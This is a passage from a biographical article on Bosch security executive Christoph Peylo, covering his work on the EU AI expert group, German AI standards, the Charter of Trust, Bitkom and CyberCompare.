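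These figures are invented, but they show how much his argument depends on attacks being cheap. It works less well against someone who has picked out a single company, such as the patient attackers that Telekom tried to lure with fake employees. A spy may accept a very high cost for a valuable secret. The two measures also seem to help each other, since a ban only has to stop a little over half of the payments if an attempt costs €10.

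Peylo was also sceptical that Microsoft, Google and other large providers would take over the security market. A company can outsource its security along with its IT if one provider's cloud services cover everything it needs, but he knew few companies for which this was feasible. His main message to other security chiefs was that cybersecurity starts with software development and also involves the users. He said people are better at dealing with dangers they can touch than with unpatched systems and badly tested software, so someone has to explain those risks to them.

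### Chief Cyber Security Officer

Peylo was Chief Cyber Security Officer by July 2024, according to an archived copy of his IAPP profile from that month. The 2022 slides list only his Digital Trust title, so he probably took up the post between October 2022 and July 2024. He leads a global team that protects Bosch's infrastructure, products and services. This is a wider job than protecting the company's own network, because Bosch's products are used in other people's cars, kitchens and factories.

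He kept the Digital Trust project when he took the new post. Evanta's profile describes him as leading Bosch's AI governance, including compliance with the AI Act, but doesn't use the name Digital Trust. This may be the same work under a plainer name, or Bosch may have ended the project but continued the work.

In 2024 he gave a talk called "From Design to Launch: Implementing AI Governance at Scale" at an IAPP conference. The conference was in Brussels, according to *4 Lessons You Need To Know from IAPP AI Governance Global 2024* (2024), a 7 June summary by the software vendor Transcend. There is no public account of what Peylo said. The title suggests that he discussed governance as part of product development, which would fit his earlier view that trust has to cover a product's whole life.

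AIDAQ's *Implementing the AI Act* (2024) also lists him as Chief Cybersecurity Officer, on a panel on 25 September with the head of TÜV AI.Lab and a partner at Boston Consulting Group. Qwoted's *DACH CISO Executive Summit 2024* (2024), the programme of a meeting of security chiefs in Frankfurt on 26 November, gives him the same title.

An undated CyberCompare programme gives a better idea of his concerns in the job. According to the description of his session, "Protecting the receiving End", companies can't strike back at their attackers, at least for now, and passive defence lets the attacker choose the time and method. The session was to discuss how companies could deal with this efficiently. One answer, based on his earlier argument about costs, is for companies to make themselves expensive to attack.

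The latest evidence of his post is a membership list in Evanta's *Join a powerful network of C-level peers*, on a page that announces events from 21 January 2026 onwards. It still lists him as Chief Cyber Security Officer, but at "Bosch North America". The company name is probably a mistake, because the group is for security chiefs in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the other sources place him at Robert Bosch GmbH, the German parent company. He was probably still in the post at the start of 2026, but such lists can be out of date, and no later source confirms that he holds it now.

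## Expert groups, standards work and advisory boards

While at Bosch, Peylo has sat on at least six boards and committees. His IAPP speaker profile mentions four. The other two, a successor to the German standards group and the advisory board of the consulting firm CyberCompare, appear only on those bodies' own pages. The bodies' own records support every seat except the one in the Charter of Trust, but only one seat appears on a list from 2026.

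| Body | Whom he represented | Known dates | Held in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Probably Bosch | From June 2018 | No, the group ended in July 2020 |
| Steering group for the German AI standardisation roadmap | Bosch | August 2019 to November 2020 | No |
| German AI coordination group | Two industry associations | On a list from between late 2021 and May 2025 | Unclear |
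| Charter of Trust | Probably Bosch | July 2024 | Unclear |
| Bitkom's AI working group | Bosch | July 2024 to 2026 | Yes |
| CyberCompare advisory board | Unclear | From about 2022 | Unclear |

### The Commission's expert group

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and advise it on policy and investment. According to the Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the head of its digital department appointed the members for two years. They received travel costs but no pay, and their recommendations did not bind the Commission. In the call, the Commission planned for up to 30 members, but it appointed 52, including a philosopher, a trade unionist, a consumer advocate and employees of Google, IBM, SAP and BMW.

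Some applicants joined in a personal capacity and had to act independently and declare their interests. Others represented an interest shared by several organisations. Organisations could also become members and nominate a representative, whose competence, experience and rank the Commission then assessed.

Peylo most likely sat as Bosch's representative. The list of members gave his title as Global Head of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, and in a statement from around the start of 2020 Bosch said that it had itself "signed up to" the group. The job title alone would be weak evidence, since the list gave professors' titles too. The Commission's register of expert groups should show whether he represented Bosch, because the call required the register to list members appointed in a personal capacity separately from organisations.

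The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list Peylo among the 44 members who attended the first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The members split into small groups twice, first to rank themes for the ethics guidelines and then to discuss how Europe could become more competitive in AI. Suggestions included a single A4 page explaining how to put the guidelines into practice and a European quality mark for AI data. The quality mark somewhat resembles the trust label that Peylo later helped to start, but the minutes don't name the speakers.

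After that the members worked in two groups, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. It is unclear which one Peylo joined. The Commission encouraged members to blog about their work, but no post, draft or comment by him has been found. There is no firm evidence that he stayed until the end. Some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, though Bosch's statement suggests that the company was still involved in early 2020.

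Peylo's membership of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence shows that the Commission accepted him, and the minutes show that he took part at least once. Neither shows that he wrote any of the group's texts or agreed with every sentence. The group was supposed to decide by consensus, and in a group of 52, members usually have to accept some passages to get others. If it came to a vote, a simple majority was enough, and the losing side could attach its reasons. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) carried a notice that the text did not prejudice members' individual positions on specific points.

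### Seven requirements and a checklist

The group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. They call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a short summary, names four underlying principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system reached its result. The guidelines turn these into seven requirements. For a program that ranks job applicants, they might mean the following:

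- **Human agency and oversight:** a recruiter can overrule the ranking.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** an unusual page layout doesn't push a good CV to the bottom.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the program uses only the data it needs and keeps it safe.
- **Transparency:** applicants know that a program ranked them and can learn why they came where they did.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** equally qualified men and women do equally well.
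- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the makers consider the program's energy use and its effect on the labour market.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for mistakes, and applicants know where to complain.

The requirements can conflict. To check whether the program treats men and women equally, its makers need to know each applicant's sex, which they might otherwise leave out to protect privacy.

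The guidelines came with a list of questions to help developers apply them. According to the European Commission, anyone could try the list and comment on it between 26 June and 1 December 2019, and the Commission's feedback channels included a survey and in-depth interviews. The group presented the final version, a self-assessment called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020.

According to the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the group ended its mandate on 23 July, six days after the checklist, with a report on healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. There is no evidence that Peylo worked on the report, though he would have been an obvious person to ask about manufacturing, which is Bosch's business.

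In his 2022 slides, Peylo said that the Commission had adopted the group's view of lawful, ethical and robust AI in its proposal for the AI Act. This is broadly right, but EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that only five of the seven requirements went into the proposal. The Commission had considered environmental and social well-being too vague for a law. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 mentions all seven, but as non-binding principles.

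### Did industry have too many seats?

EUobserver also criticised the group's make-up, counting 26 business representatives among 56 experts, alongside 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) put the final membership at 50, including 23 from industry. The higher total probably includes people who left early and their replacements. Industry's share was about 46% by either count, so the argument is about whether that was too much.

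Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation in the group, called the number of civil society members, six, "very, very low" and complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. He was wrong about the criteria, which the 2018 call had listed. But criteria such as relevant experience and good English don't determine how many seats each side should get. EUobserver reported that, according to internal documents, the EU had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

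EU commissioner Breton replied for the Commission that the group needed companies of different types, sizes and sectors because it had to cover investment and other subjects besides ethics. This is a reasonable explanation for having many companies, but not for why only six of the 50 final members came from civil society, especially as the Commission had already gone well beyond its original limit of 30.

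The clearest example of industry influence that EUobserver reported concerns "red lines", uses of AI that the group would have asked the EU to prohibit. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who led the work on them, said that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document, and that the chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to take it out. The final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead of red lines.

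Metzinger didn't say which companies had made the threat, so the story is no evidence of Peylo's position. Bosch later used the term "red lines" in its own code of ethics, but that isn't much evidence either, because a company may willingly set limits for itself and still object to a list that could become law.

### German AI standards

In 2019 Peylo also joined a German project to work out which technical standards AI would need. Standards are agreed specifications, usually voluntary, that let a buyer and a supplier mean the same thing by a word like "robust". The German Institute for Standardization (DIN) and the federal economics ministry founded a steering group for the project on 1 August, led by the computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) lists Peylo, for Robert Bosch GmbH, among the group's 18 founding members.

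DIN's *Steering group for the Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a list of former members, still includes Peylo, although IBM, for example, had changed its representative by then. He therefore probably served for the whole period up to November 2020, when DIN and DKE, the equivalent body for electrical engineering, published the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*. The steering group decided on the structure and direction of this first edition, while around 300 experts helped to develop it, so Peylo probably did more supervising than drafting.

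The roadmap set out which AI standards existed and where new ones were urgently needed. DIN later listed projects that addressed these needs, including specifications for assessing risk over a system's whole life, for explainability, for tools that test AI, and for fairness in financial services. Some were very specialised, such as a set of terms for AI on the railways.

One of the projects deals with uncertainty in machine learning. Many AI systems report how confident they are in an answer, and a well-calibrated system is right as often as it claims to be:

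P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose a factory camera classifies 1,000 welds as faulty, each with 90% confidence. About 900 of them should be faulty. If only 700 are, the factory will scrap three times as many good parts as it expected. An agreed way to measure the difference between confidence and accuracy would let the factory compare cameras from two suppliers, which it can't do if each supplier means something different by 90%.

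In May 2021 three federal ministries replaced the steering group with an AI coordination group, whose job was to put the recommendations into practice. DIN lists Peylo as a member, now representing the German associations of mechanical engineering companies (VDMA) and car makers (VDA) rather than simply his employer, with "Bosch" in brackets after his name. The two associations presumably chose him or at least accepted him, which suggests some standing outside his own company. The list is undated, but it uses a name that the economics ministry had only from December 2021 to May 2025.

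### The Charter of Trust

The Charter of Trust is an alliance of companies and other organisations that promotes cybersecurity. Siemens and eight industry partners started it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018 with a charter of ten principles. Bosch probably joined four years later, when the alliance merged with the Digital Trust Forum. Siemens' *Charter of Trust and Digital Trust Forum join forces for greater cybersecurity* (2022) lists Bosch as a signatory and Tanja Rückert, Bosch's chief digital officer, as a new member of the board of directors.

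IAPP's profile lists Peylo on the alliance's "board of managers". No other source mentions this seat, and the Siemens release doesn't mention him. The board may be a working-level body below the directors, which would make sense because Peylo's Digital Trust project appears to have belonged to Rückert's department, and a chief digital officer would need someone to do the regular work. The phrase "board of managers" could also be a loose translation.

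By the time of the merger, the alliance had agreed on minimum security requirements for its members' suppliers and promoted "security by default", which means that a product arrives with its protections switched on. A new router, for instance, would come with its own password instead of a standard one that the owner has to replace. If Peylo arrived with Bosch, he deserves little credit for this work. The alliance next planned to develop a common way to evaluate the security of supply chains across industries, but it is unclear how far the alliance got or whether he worked on it.

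### Bitkom

Bitkom is a German association of digital companies. IAPP's profile describes Peylo as a member of the "Advisory Board of BITKOM AI", while Bitkom's *Artificial Intelligence* lists him on the board of its AI working group. These are most likely the same seat. The board's other seven members come from companies including SAP, Microsoft, BMW and the translation firm DeepL. It is unclear how Bitkom fills the seats.

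The first event announced on the page is in September 2026, so the list probably dates from that summer. It is the best evidence for any of his current seats. The page still lists him as Bosch's Chief Cybersecurity Officer, several months after the January list gave him a similar title.

Bitkom comments on laws and government plans on behalf of its members. In its August 2026 response to the government's plans for AI, Bitkom (2026) argued that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and that the government should make this a central planning scenario. It also complained that Germany meant to spend only a little over €1 billion on non-military AI in 2027, about 0.2% of a budget of more than €555 billion.

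There is no sign that Peylo wrote the paper. A member of the AI working group's board may well have seen it in advance, but a large association needs a position that most of its members can accept, and its staff often write the papers. His appearances at Bitkom events, such as the 2024 panel on the AI Act, which a Bitkom policy officer moderated, are better evidence of what he did himself.

### CyberCompare

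Peylo's seat at CyberCompare was only partly an outside appointment. According to its *Code of Conduct*, the firm began as an initiative within the Bosch Group and is now independent. Its founder, Jannis Stemmann, had been a manager at Bosch. CyberCompare says it takes no commission from the security companies it recommends.

Peylo probably joined the advisory board around the beginning of 2022. CyberCompare's archive page *The world of cyber insurance* lists the interview announcing his appointment next to an article about the firm's "Benchmark Report 01/22". The article calls the firm "Bosch's CyberCompare", so it was still part of the Bosch group at about that time. CyberCompare's *European Cybersecurity Panel*, a page about a discussion Peylo took part in, also gives one host's employer as "Bosch CyberCompare".

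Peylo sat on the advisory board of CyberCompare, then part of Bosch, while he was a senior manager in another part of the company. The board also had a member from outside Bosch, Clare Patterson, a former chief information officer of Shell Energy. It is unclear what, if anything, the board decides. CyberCompare still advertises an advisory board of experienced IT and security chiefs, but there is no dated evidence that Peylo remained on it after the firm left Bosch.
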